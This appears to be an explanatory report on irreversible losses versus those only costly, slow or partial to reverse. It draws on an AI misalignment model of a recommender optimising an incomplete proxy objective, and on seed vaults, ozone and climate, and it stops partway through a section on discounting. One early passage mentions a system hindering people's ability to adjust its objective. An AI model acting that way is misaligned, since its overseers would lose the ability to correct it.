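# Irreversible losses and losses that are only costly, slow or partial to reverse

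## Correcting an objective after a loss, and four ways a loss can resist correction

An irreversible change is one that nobody can undo. Physicists use the word strictly, but doctors, economists and environmental policymakers often apply it to losses that people could undo at great expense, over several generations, or only in part. The difference matters for any plan that relies on correcting mistakes after people discover them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed such a plan for systems whose goals nobody can write down in full.

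Suppose a company sets a recommender system, the software that chooses which videos or posts a user sees next, to increase advertising revenue and the quality of users' engagement. Both figures go up, but a year or two later the owners find that the platform's community has deteriorated. People quarrel more and trust each other less, and some of the members who kept discussions going have left. The owners had always cared about the community but had not included it in the objective. They now add it and hope the community recovers.

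The set-up comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). A designer cares about four things (advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being) but gives the system only the first two. In the paper, a system's principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts. A proxy objective is the goal the principal gives the system, which includes only some of what the principal cares about.

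Proxy objectives leave things out because designers make errors, engineering is expensive, and some valuable things are hard to measure. In the recommender example, revenue is easy to count, engagement quality and diversity take money and effort to assess, and community well-being is extremely difficult to measure. Economists see the same problem in contracts, which never cover every circumstance the parties would care about if it arose.

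Omitting diversity and well-being from the system's objective does harm mainly because they compete with revenue and engagement for users' limited attention and screen space. Past some point, more of one means less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this limit by requiring that the squares of the four scores add up to no more than 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each. The four scores themselves total about 17.6. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises at first, reaching the maximum of 20 when all four scores are 5. The system keeps going because its objective gives no weight to diversity or well-being. If zero is the lowest possible score, it finishes with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.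 The proxy score, which counts only revenue and engagement, rises throughout, from 4 to 10 to about 14.1, so an owner who watches only that score sees steady progress.

Given the same numbers, revising the objective is attractive. Owners who stepped in around the midpoint would keep the early gains and escape most of the later loss. They would not need to list everything they value beforehand, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider impractical and perhaps impossible; they would only need to recognise a loss when they saw one. Companies already revise their objectives all the time. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's formal model, regular revision can also guarantee improvement for the principal, under certain assumptions and provided the system does not change the world faster than people can react. This approach, called the correct-after-noticing strategy in this report, is to act on an objective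 known to be incomplete, watch the results, and revise the objective once a loss is seen.

### What the strategy needs

Correcting an objective after a loss works only if four conditions hold. Someone must notice the loss, and someone must still be able to change the system. There must also be a way to reverse the loss, and reversing it must be worth the resources it takes.

A loss can be hard to notice because the things designers omit are often the ones they could not measure. The owners of the recommender get a revenue figure every day, but they may learn about the state of the community from a survey two years later, or from a newspaper. The noticing lag is the time between the start of a loss and its discovery by someone able to act on it, and it can be long even when the loss is grave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos.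 Regulators often disregarded possible harms of this kind for lack of proof of a causal connection, and by the time researchers had established the connection with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

Control can fail for technical or social reasons. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the system must not hinder people's ability to adjust its objective. A more common obstacle is that the people who notice a loss are not in charge. Users of the platform may see the community weakening long before the owners do, but have no access to the objective. The owners have access, but by the time they notice, they may depend on the revenue. Similarly, Pols and Romijn (2013) point out in *Irreversible Social Change* that a new law can be irreversible for an individual who has to live under it but reversible for the government.

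Even if the right people correct the objective promptly, they may only stop the loss from growing, because a new objective changes what the system does next and may not undo what it has already done. In the arithmetic above, a score can rise as easily as it fell, but the members who left the platform may have joined another one, and a better ranking of posts will not by itself bring them back. The strategy therefore needs a way to get from the damaged state to the earlier one, or to a state the principal would accept instead.

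The last requirement is that reversing the loss must be worth the cost. If winning the members back would cost ten times what the owners think the community is worth, they will leave it as it is, and the correction will in practice have come too late. Much depends on who judges the community's worth, since a cost that is rightly excessive to the company may seem modest to the people who lost their community.

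### Four degrees of resistance

Noticing and control depend largely on the people and the system involved, but whether a loss can be reversed, and how easily, quickly and fully, depends more on the loss itself. A loss can resist correction in four ways.

A loss is strictly irreversible if no amount of time, money or skill could undo it. For example, if someone burns the only copy of a diary that nobody else has read, nobody can recover the words.

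A prohibitively costly loss is one that somebody could undo, but only at a cost greater than the benefit of undoing it. An insurer writes off a crumpled ten-year-old car for this reason. A good mechanic could straighten the frame and replace the engine, but the bill would exceed the car's value.

A slowly reversible loss can be fully reversed, but only after decades, generations or longer. A couple who lose their savings at thirty-five and rebuild them by sixty-five have recovered all the money, but that does not give them back the thirty years they spent without their full savings.

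Degraded restoration is a recovery that falls short of the original in quality, quantity or identity. A dropped bowl that has been glued together can hold fruit but not soup. Such cases fit the account in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) of losses that people describe as "gone forever", which covers losses where nothing can restore the earlier state and losses where something can, but not enough.

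A loss can resist correction in one of these ways or in several, so the degrees do not form a single scale. The car is expensive to repair, but the work takes weeks and could in principle be complete. Mending the bowl takes only an evening and a tube of glue, but the bowl will never be as good as it was. The savings come back in full, and the loss is bad because of the wait. A loss can also be slow, costly and partial to reverse all at once, as it would be if the owners of the recommender spent heavily on moderators and events for ten years and ended up with a friendly community half the size of the old one, made up mostly of newcomers.

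Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore the functional performance of a system. He treats it as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as an absolute end. The degree depends on three variables: how long the effects last, how much it costs to revoke them, and whether a substitute could replace what was lost. Substitutability depends on how much people value a thing's strict identity and how much they value its function.

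The variables interact. Verbruggen proposes measuring the cost of revoking an action for a given degree of substitutability, and treating that cost as something that varies with time. This means deciding what would count as getting the thing back before estimating the cost. If any lively community will do, the owners might manage in two years on a moderate budget. If it has to contain most of the former members, the cost is much higher, and it probably grows each year as those members settle elsewhere. If it has to be the same community with its history unbroken, recovering it may be impossible on any budget. Spending more can also speed up the recovery, and a person short of money can accept a poorer result, so a loss called "slow" to reverse is often slow only at the price somebody is prepared to pay.

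Whether a loss is strictly irreversible therefore depends partly on how one describes it. The burnt diary cannot be recovered as a record of particular words, though the notebook itself can be replaced for a few coins. This does not make strict irreversibility a matter of taste, because once the description is fixed, there is a fact about whether anyone could bring the thing back. But two people who agree on all the physical facts can still disagree about whether the loss is irreversible, because they disagree about what was lost.

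### Three senses of one word

People use the word "irreversible" for all of this and for other things too. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, examined how the word is used in writing on sustainable development and on the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that uncertainty about a threatened harm is no excuse for failing to guard against it. He distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. For each, he identified a realm to which the term applies and whether it is purely descriptive or also implies a judgement of good or bad.

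The thermodynamic sense of irreversibility applies to matter and physical processes. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, cite Manson for the view that this sense is descriptive, referring to a property found throughout the physical world without implying that anything has gone wrong. It is closely connected with entropy, loosely a measure of disorder, which everyday processes increase overall. A process can be irreversible in this sense without causing a strictly irreversible loss. The melting of an ice cube on a warm table is thermodynamically irreversible, but anyone with a freezer can refreeze the water in a few hours, increasing entropy elsewhere. Since practically every real process is thermodynamically irreversible, describing a loss this way does not show whether it is grave or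 trivial.

Clinical usage is a reasonable guide to the medical sense of "irreversible", which applies to the condition of a living body. A doctor who tells a patient that damage to a nerve is irreversible means that the lost function will not return. This is a factual claim about the nerve and about medicine, but "damage" and "recovery" already presuppose a standard of healthy functioning, which is a reason to regard the sense as partly evaluative. It is also less precise than it looks. In *The reversibility of death*, Cole argues that the irreversibility condition in medical definitions of death is ambiguous and has unacceptable consequences on any plausible reading. One possible ambiguity is whether "irreversible" means that no treatment available today would work, or that no possible treatment ever could. A doctor can often be confident that no current treatment would work, but hardly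 ever that no possible treatment could.

In the economic sense, the result of a choice is irreversible when it could be reversed but doing so would cost too much. This corresponds closely to a prohibitively costly loss. There is a good case for calling this sense partly evaluative too, because judging a cost too high requires putting some value on what it would buy. Buhr and colleagues observe that in ecosystem management "irreversibility" may reflect a deliberate decision that effects are too costly to reverse. Readers who take the word as a finding of natural science will assume that nobody had a choice.

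Environmental researchers mix these uses. Buhr and colleagues reviewed 91 scientific articles in which reversibility or irreversibility played a substantial role, and found that about three quarters defined neither term. They conclude that irreversibility has become what philosophers call a thick concept in this field, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. They contrast this with the neutral thermodynamic term, citing Manson.

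### Where the views divide

Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows in one direction. Others might claim that people could in principle undo the effects of any change, given enough time, energy and resources, in which case no loss is irreversible. Pols and Romijn require a useful definition to avoid both results. Their definition always refers to a particular party. A change is irreversible for that party if its effects will probably last at least the party's lifetime, the party cannot undo them or acquire the means to do so, and the change has either removed something the party has reason to consider irreplaceable or introduced something it has reason to think has no functional equivalent. A 99-year lease of land to a foreign investor may therefore be irreversible for the smallholders who farmed it but reversible for Tanzania.

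Other writers emphasize one of these elements, and their choice depends a good deal on what they want the word for. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on environment and development, states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage", so a wider definition means more occasions for precaution. Sunstein separates two further approaches. One ties irreversibility to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The other ties it to losses that are different in kind from the rest, or even unique. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned with outcomes that destroy humanity's longterm potential, the set of futures that remain open to it. A principal who relies on noticing losses and then correcting them wants to know in advance which losses will still be repairable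 when they come to light. These purposes may call for different definitions, so the question is which of the four degrees should count as irreversible for each purpose.

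## The view that only impossibility makes a loss irreversible

On the strict view, a loss is irreversible only if nobody could ever undo it. Of all the uses of "irreversible", this one most plainly fits the word.

The main attraction of this view is that whether a loss is irreversible does not depend on people's budgets or time scales. Suppose a flood soaks the paper archives of two towns, and only one can afford to freeze-dry the pages. If irreversibility depended on cost, the same damage would be reversible in the rich town and irreversible in the poor one, and would become reversible there if the town won a grant. If it depended on time scale, felling an oak plantation would be irreversible for a minister facing an election but reversible for a forester who plans in centuries. On the strict view, both losses are reversible for everyone. New technology does not change a loss's status either,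 though it may show that people mistook a loss they could not yet reverse for one that nobody ever could.

A fixed line between reversible and irreversible losses is useful for planning. A principal who learns that a loss would be strictly irreversible knows that a repair fund is pointless and that any protection has to be in place before the loss.

The strict view also guards against overuse of the word "irreversible". Buhr and colleagues found that environmental researchers apply it both to terminal events, which no technique could reverse, and to changes that are irreversible only on time scales that matter to people. They also examined 319 articles that used the vocabulary in passing. Nearly two-thirds did not specify the concept and 38 per cent contained a warning, so the word probably often served to stress a danger. Rosier and colleagues, in a 2021 article that the review quotes, followed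 earlier studies in calling one kind of change "irreversible" and then needed "permanently irreversible" for another. A defender of the strict view could fairly blame that phrase on years of loose usage.

But "nobody could ever undo it" is a harder test to apply than it looks, because one short argument implies that every loss meets it and another implies that no loss does.

### Every loss, or none

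Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives two examples of how the passage of time makes every loss irreversible. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he never gets the working time back. If an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, people cannot have the oil when they would otherwise have had it. Any loss involves going without something for a time, and nobody can get that time back, so part of every loss is irreversible. Sunstein accepts this but finds this sense of irreversibility unhelpful. The oil is still in the ground, and anyone who calls it irreversibly lost means the oil at a particular date.

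A second argument for the same conclusion comes from physics. Suppose a box has a partition down the middle and 100 gas molecules, all in the left half. If someone removes the partition, the molecules move around at random, and soon roughly half are on each side. No force drives them apart. Counting only which half each molecule is in, there is one arrangement with all 100 on the left and about 10²⁹ with 50 on each side, so random motion almost always leads to a roughly even spread. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer sees from outside (strictly, it increases with the logarithm of that number). Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from tiny fluctuations.

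A piston could squeeze the gas back into the left half, but this would give off heat, as refreezing a melted ice cube does, and the heat would raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least as much as the entropy of the gas fell. The argument is that every real process increases total entropy, so undoing one completely, including its effects on the surroundings, would reduce total entropy. Since the second law rules this out, the argument concludes that nobody ever completely undoes anything.

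The weak step is requiring that the surroundings be restored too. A person who wants the gas back on the left does not mind if the room ends up a fraction of a degree warmer. The argument from time makes a similar mistake. It expands what was lost to a thing at a particular date, while this argument expands it to the state of the whole world, and so both make every loss irreversible.

The opposite argument starts from the fluctuations. With 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all on the left at a given moment is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. If they reshuffled a trillion times a second, this would happen about once in 40 billion years, nearly three times the present age of the universe. A cubic centimetre of air contains more than 10¹⁹ molecules, so the wait is vastly longer, but the chance is never zero.

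Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, applies the quantum version of this point to the idea of a future that is no longer possible. Under quantum physics, even the most unlikely rearrangements of matter have a minute probability, so if humanity went extinct, a fluctuation could restore it exactly. Anything with some probability is possible, so humanity's return would remain possible, as would the return of a burnt diary. If only impossibility makes a loss irreversible, then perhaps nothing is irreversible.

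One might answer that a fluctuation is a bare possibility and not a live one. Greaves replies that the distinction must then depend on how large the probabilities are. This is awkward for the strict view, because somebody would have to choose a threshold. In practice the choice might hardly matter, because the chance of a fluctuation rebuilding a diary is so far below that of any ordinary long shot that almost any threshold would separate them.

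A better answer is that strict irreversibility concerns what people could do. Nobody can cause a random fluctuation, or use money or skill to make one more likely. Over a long enough wait, even a very unlikely fluctuation would become probable, but the universe may not last that long. *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* infers from the possibility of observers formed by vacuum fluctuations that the universe will probably decay before such observers become too common. The strict view would be poorly supported if it depended on this speculative inference.

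Waiting for a fluctuation to turn the ash back into the right diary is also unreliable, because vastly more fluctuations would produce a wrong one, with a wrong word, a wrong page or another person's life in it. A reader could identify the right diary only with a record of what the original contained, and anyone with that record could copy it instead of waiting.

### Whether a record survives

This suggests a repair to the strict view. A loss is strictly irreversible when no record survives from which anyone could rebuild the thing.

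If a fire destroys one copy of a novel of about half a million characters and a library has another, a printer can reproduce the text exactly for a few pounds. If the fire destroys the only copy, there is still plenty of paper and ink, but nobody knows which characters to print. The two fires may be physically identical, so nobody could tell from the ashes alone whether the loss was strict, because that depends on whether another copy exists elsewhere.

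But the ashes raise a difficulty. In Newton's mechanics every motion is reversible in principle, and on the usual understanding of quantum theory, the complete present state of an isolated system fixes its past. So a full description of the ash, smoke, warmed air and escaping light would, in theory, still determine every word of the novel. If that counted as a surviving record, no loss would be strict. A defender can reply that a record has to be something somebody could collect, and that nobody could collect all of this one, because some of the fire's light has escaped into space and nothing can overtake it.

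Extinction is a more important test. Sunstein writes that a lost species is "probably lost forever", and Buhr and colleagues give extinction as an example of a terminal event. The information criterion divides extinctions into two groups. Suppose two frog species die out in the same year, and biologists have frozen living cells from one but only drawings and a recording of the call of the other. The frozen cells contain the first frog's genome, so a future laboratory would have something to work from, even if none today could turn them into a frog. The drawings and recording are compatible with countless genomes. The second loss is therefore strictly irreversible, while the first may be only very difficult to reverse, though people could still dispute whether the laboratory's frog was the old species or a substitute. Buhr and colleagues also count severe water pollution as terminal. Under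 the information criterion, that looks wrong for the water, since chemists know what clean water is, but it may be right for whatever lived in it.

Writers on death have worked out the criterion most fully. The example definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* include the irreversible cessation of the organism's integrated functioning and the irreversible loss of personhood. Both rely on the word "irreversible", which Cole finds ambiguous. In *Prospects of a Cure for “Death”*, Donaldson (1990) describes death as a collection of conditions that the medicine of a particular era cannot treat, so a patient who is dead in one era might not be dead in another.

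The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, in *Information-Theoretic Death*, proposes a test that would not change with the era: a person is dead once the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them, even in principle. He compares the body to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working, but the pattern of magnetisation on its disk survives, and with enough effort someone could repair the machine with its memory intact. Merkle argues that a person whose heart has stopped is in a similar position, because the synapses and other structures critical to brain function remain identifiable for at least several hours. But cremation destroys the information in those structures, just as people destroy the information in classified documents by burning them and stirring the ashes.

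Merkle's test partly answers Cole's complaint. It concerns what any possible treatment could do, and in a case such as cremation a doctor could apply it with confidence. Merkle uses it to defend cryonics, the practice of storing people at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them. However, he moves quickly from claiming that someone could infer the state of a person's memory and personality to claiming that someone could restore the person. A surviving record removes one obstacle to restoration, but there may be others, just as a complete plan of a cathedral does not guarantee that anyone could build it.

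The criterion also does not specify how much of a record is enough. Merkle notes that a finite number of bits would describe any object of limited size, and that a person's memory and personality would take vastly fewer bits than a complete physical description of the brain, but this does not show where the threshold lies. *Defining Death* places it at the point where the brain loses the information the person values, which could make the same injury fatal for one patient and not for another. An advocate answers in *Does Personal Identity Survive Cryopreservation?* that people can tell when identity is irretrievably gone without first defining it exactly. This is convincing when the brain has been reduced to ashes, but less so when it has lost a third of its connections.

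Books raise the same problem in a milder form. If the only surviving text of the novel lacks its last chapter, or is a translation, much of the novel is recoverable but not all of it. As with the burnt diary, people can apply the strict view consistently only once they have settled what was lost. It can also be hard to know whether a loss is irreversible, because someone would have to establish that no copy exists anywhere, including in attics nobody has searched.

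### Galaxies beyond reach

A record sometimes doesn't help reverse a loss. Astronomers can photograph galaxies that nobody will ever be able to visit, and more galaxies become unreachable every year.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains why. The space between distant galaxies is expanding, and on the standard cosmological model the expansion is accelerating. As a spacecraft or a flash of light travels towards a distant galaxy, the space ahead of it keeps expanding. If the galaxy is now more than about 16.5 billion light years away, even light that leaves today will never reach it. The region within that limit, which Ord calls the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the region people can currently observe.

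Measured on a grid that expands with space, the radius of this region is shrinking by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about three divided by 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. Light that left those galaxies earlier still reaches Earth, so the record of them survives, but people lose any chance of reaching or affecting them. No amount of money or skill will restore that chance, and more galaxies are lost the longer people wait.

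This is about as strict as a loss can be, but it is small. On Ord's figures, a civilisation would lose about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies within reach if it waited a million years before setting out, about 2 per cent if it waited 100 million years, and about 20 per cent if it waited a billion. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the spacecraft, or the chance of surviving until the launch, by one part in 5 billion. Ord (2020) makes the same point against a strategy of haste in *The precipice*. Anyone who reserves "irreversible" for strict losses therefore cannot assume that these are the losses that matter most.

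Even here, whether a loss counts as impossible to reverse depends on a theory that could be wrong, so physicists can change their minds about the limits even if the limits don't change. Ord notes that the limits may not hold if the expansion of space stops accelerating. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* mentions the possibility that strong gravitational effects might allow life or information to cross apparent causal boundaries. Merkle similarly concedes that certain kinds of time travel could reverse death.

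### Copies made in advance

Access to a galaxy cannot be backed up, but when reversing a loss depends on a surviving record, people can often decide beforehand whether the loss will be reversible.

If a crop variety that farmers no longer grow survives only as a packet of seed in one freezer, and the freezer fails, no breeder can recreate it. A duplicate kept elsewhere prevents this loss. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on the Norwegian Arctic island of Spitsbergen, has stored such duplicates since 2008. According to the vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco*, one early depositor was the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA), whose gene bank in Aleppo, Syria, held 150,000 samples from more than 100 countries. Between 2008 and 2014, ICARDA sent duplicates of about 116,000 of them to the vault.

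The Syrian conflict escalated in 2012. By 2015 the Aleppo bank could not operate, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019). Norway's agriculture ministry, quoted in Common Dreams (2015), described the bank as "still operative" but unable to regrow enough seed to meet demand. ICARDA had certainly lost normal use of the collection, but this does not prove that the seeds in Aleppo were dead.

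In September 2015 ICARDA asked for some of its duplicates back. It was the first withdrawal from the vault, which then held about 860,000 samples, as Keyton (2015), in *Syrian seeds withdrawn from Arctic 'doomsday vault'*, reported. Two more followed, and by the end ICARDA had retrieved everything it had deposited from Aleppo. Its own records give these numbers of samples:

| Year | To Lebanon | To Morocco | Total |
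|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2015 | 8,781 | 29,290 | 38,071 |
| 2017 | 19,891 | 34,465 | 54,356 |
| 2019 | 7,615 | 16,434 | 24,049 |
| All three | 36,287 | 80,189 | 116,476 |

Other counts differ slightly. The Crop Trust, which helps run the vault, puts the second withdrawal at 52,451 in *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn From Seed Vault* (2017).

ICARDA's staff had sown the first batch of seeds by November 2015, according to the Norwegian Government's *New retrievement of seeds from Svalbard Global Seed Vault*. ICARDA reported that the seeds from the first two withdrawals germinated well. It used them to set up new gene banks in Lebanon and Morocco, grew fresh seed and began sending duplicates back to Svalbard. By February 2022 it had almost 100,000 samples in the vault again, close to the level before the withdrawals, according to the Crop Trust's *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault*.

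Without duplicates, losing the Aleppo seeds would have been strictly irreversible for any variety that existed nowhere else. Because duplicates existed, the loss was only costly to reverse, though repairing it took new facilities and more than six years of work. Ali Shehadeh, an ICARDA curator, acknowledged that depositing, withdrawing and transporting seeds can take a lot of resources, but called the costs small compared with the seeds' value for future food supplies. He had an interest in saying so, but the comparison is plausible because no later spending could have replaced a variety with no surviving seed.

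The duplicates also made it less important to notice the danger early. ICARDA began depositing seeds four years before the conflict escalated and could retrieve them years afterwards, so the rescue did not depend on anyone recognising in 2012 how bad things would become.

But a backup protects only what somebody has copied. About 33,500 of the samples in Aleppo had no duplicate in Svalbard. Making duplicates takes time, effort and money that many gene banks lack, the Crop Trust says in Food Ingredients First's *Arctic “doomsday vault” in Norway gets 14,000 new seed samples*. The article also reports a deposit from a Sudanese collection that civil war had nearly destroyed. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault*, Ukraine sent 773 samples in 2026, its first deposit since Russia's full-scale invasion, and about a tenth of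 its national collection now has a duplicate in the vault.

People also have to choose what to copy before they know what they will lose. If designers leave something out of a system's objective because nobody thought of it or could measure it, they may well leave it out of the backup for the same reason.

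## The view that irreversibility depends on the time scale

On the strict view, felling an oak plantation is reversible for everyone because somebody could replant it, even though a seventy-year-old is unlikely to live long enough to walk under mature trees there again. Climate scientists and ecologists often specify a time period instead, so the loss of the plantation is irreversible over the next 20 years but reversible over the next 200.

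Defining irreversibility relative to a time scale suits the study of ice sheets and forests. Both can return given enough time, so "irreversible" would rarely apply to either if it meant "can never be undone". Researchers can also estimate recovery times from physics and the geological record, but they can't observe that a change lasts forever. Planners, too, often need to know whether something will recover in time to be useful. However, someone has to choose the period, and whether a loss counts as irreversible can depend on that choice.

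### Two definitions from the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, changed its definition of irreversibility between its fifth and sixth assessment reports. The glossary of the fifth report (AR5), from 2013, defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery would take "significantly longer" than the system took to reach that state. The sixth report (AR6), from 2021, defines a state as irreversible if natural recovery takes "substantially longer than the time scale of interest", regardless of how fast the change happened. The AR5 glossary also mentioned a time scale of interest, centuries to millennia, but only as context. The AR6 glossary entry does not specify its length.

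The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose a chemical spill kills a lake's fish in a day and the lake takes five years to recover. The loss is irreversible under the AR5 comparison, because recovery takes about 1,800 times as long as the damage did. Under AR6, it is reversible if the time scale of interest is a century. Now suppose farming strips the soil from a hillside over 2,000 years, and the soil needs another 2,000 to form again. This loss is reversible under AR5, because recovery takes no longer than the damage did, but irreversible under AR6 if the time scale of interest is still a century.

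For most planning the AR6 version is better, because how fast a harm arrived is a poor guide to how long people will have to live with it. But the AR5 comparison between recovery time and damage time matters to anyone who relies on noticing losses and then correcting them. If recovery takes fifty times as long as the damage, and the two grow in proportion, every month of unnoticed damage adds about four years to the recovery.

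Both definitions consider only natural recovery. Under them, the loss of the seed collection in Aleppo would be irreversible on any time scale, because a seed collection cannot replace itself naturally. Yet ICARDA retrieved duplicates of about three-quarters of the collection within four years. The IPCC wrote its definitions for the climate, where people have much less power to intervene, and they do not transfer well to things that people can repair.

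Buhr and colleagues collected other definitions of irreversibility. Boucher and colleagues (2012) count a change as irreversible if nobody can restore the system, or if it returns only on a time scale far longer than people normally consider practical. Lenton (2014) used a test that does not depend on time, under which a change is irreversible if the system fails to recover when the pressure on it drops back below the level that tipped it over. A larger reduction may still work. For example, a shallow lake might turn murky once more than 10 tonnes of fertiliser a year run into it, and clear only if the amount falls below 4 tonnes. At 9 tonnes it would stay murky however long people waited, but at 3 it might clear within a few years. A recovery time therefore means little without an assumption about what people will do in the meantime.

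### Who chooses the period

Researchers often don't state the period they mean. Buhr and colleagues drew their 91 articles, published between 1997 and 2023, from 996 that they read in full. Only about a quarter of the 91 defined their terms, but 55 per cent gave a time scale of decades, centuries or millennia. Another 19 per cent gave none or were unclear, using phrases such as "on human timescales". Climate and Earth-system researchers tended to tie irreversibility to periods relevant to society, while ecologists tended to be vague.

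The review distinguishes a "relative" use of "irreversible", which is tied to a period, from a "categorical" use, which describes a terminal event and is close to the strict view. Both uses appear in the same literature, so a reader who sees the word without a qualifier cannot tell whether the author means "not this century" or "never".

Two influential studies of climate tipping points in the review do specify time scales, distinguishing a "political time horizon" of decades, always less than 100 years, from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A loss that takes 300 years to repair is irreversible on the political horizon but reversible on the ethical one.

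The ethical horizon sounds more demanding but, somewhat oddly, makes fewer losses irreversible. This is because a horizon can set both how far ahead to count harms and how long a recovery may take before a loss counts as irreversible. The two periods can differ. A government could count harms over 10,000 years and still treat any loss that outlasts a human lifetime as irreversible.

A long time scale can also hide permanent losses within a reversible change. Buhr and colleagues point out that the melting of ice is reversible over geological time, but species may die out as the ice melts. Calling the whole change reversible treats those species as dispensable. Researchers and ecosystem managers may also need different time scales, because researchers often think in centuries and managers in years or decades. The review therefore recommends that authors specify the time scale and whose interests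 it reflects, and that the public have a say in setting it.

### Recoveries that take decades, centuries and millions of years

The ozone layer is the best-known example of a global loss that people noticed and acted on. Starting in the 1930s, manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators and aerosol sprays. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, the lowest reading of the year fell from 194 Dobson units, a measure of the ozone overhead, in 1979 to 124 in 1985. People therefore noticed the loss within a few years of the first clear damage, but about half a century after the chemicals were first used.

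Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals, on 16 September 1987. Levels of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere did not peak until around 2000 and have since fallen by only about a third, relative to their levels before the ozone hole. Some of the chlorine and bromine can stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and old building insulation and landfills still release the banned chemicals, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025).

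The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that, if current policies continued, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In 2025 the US agencies NASA and NOAA estimated that the Antarctic would recover in the late 2060s. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), which covers their findings for the following year, gives the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals from factories that use them as raw materials could delay the recovery by up to a decade.

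Governments acted within about two years of the ozone hole's discovery, but full recovery will take at least eighty years. The hole's size in any single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica prolonged the ozone destruction. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

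The IPCC's two definitions also give different answers in this case. The damage built up over roughly 20 years, from 1980 to 2000, and recovery should take at least another 66. Under AR5's definition, the loss is probably irreversible, because recovery takes more than three times as long as the damage did. Under AR6's definition, it is reversible if the period of interest is the next century, but irreversible if it is the next decade.

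Warming lasts much longer. The IPCC concluded in AR5 that most aspects of climate change caused by carbon dioxide are irreversible because the extra gas stays in the air for so long (quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'*, 2014). Stopping emissions would stop most of the further warming but would not bring the temperature back down. The ocean would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which would cool the surface, but as it warmed it would also draw less heat from the air, which would roughly cancel that cooling.

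In the main experiment of a 2020 climate model comparison, MacDougall and colleagues simulated stopping emissions after people had released 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Fifty years later, the models showed an average cooling of 0.07°C, with individual results ranging from 0.36°C of cooling to 0.29°C of warming. Solomon and colleagues found in 2009 that temperatures would not drop significantly for at least 1,000 years after emissions stopped. Removing carbon dioxide from the air could shorten the wait, but Buhr and colleagues caution that there is no robust evidence yet that this would reverse the change in the global climate. Warming is therefore irreversible on the political horizon and largely irreversible on the shorter of the two ethical horizons.

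Mammal diversity would take far longer still to recover. Davis and colleagues estimated its recovery time in 2018 using phylogenetic diversity, the total length of all the branches on the evolutionary tree. The extinction of a species with no close relatives removes a longer branch than the extinction of one of several similar species. Humans have already helped to remove more than 300 mammal species and over 2.5 billion years of branch length. Surviving lineages add new length as they age and split, while ordinary extinctions keep removing some.

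Davis and colleagues estimated that even if extinction rates fell to their natural level within 50 years, mammals would need 3 to 5 million years to return to today's diversity, and 5 to 7 million to regain the diversity they had before modern humans. Our own species is about 300,000 years old. This loss is therefore irreversible on every time horizon that Buhr and colleagues report, although a geologist could still call it slow to reverse. The recovery would also consist of new species, so it would restore the amount of diversity but not the lost species.

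### How much worse a permanent loss is

Economists can use a discount rate to estimate how much better a recovery after a century of harm is than no recovery. The discount rate is the percentage by which they reduce the weight of a cost or benefit for each year it lies in the future.

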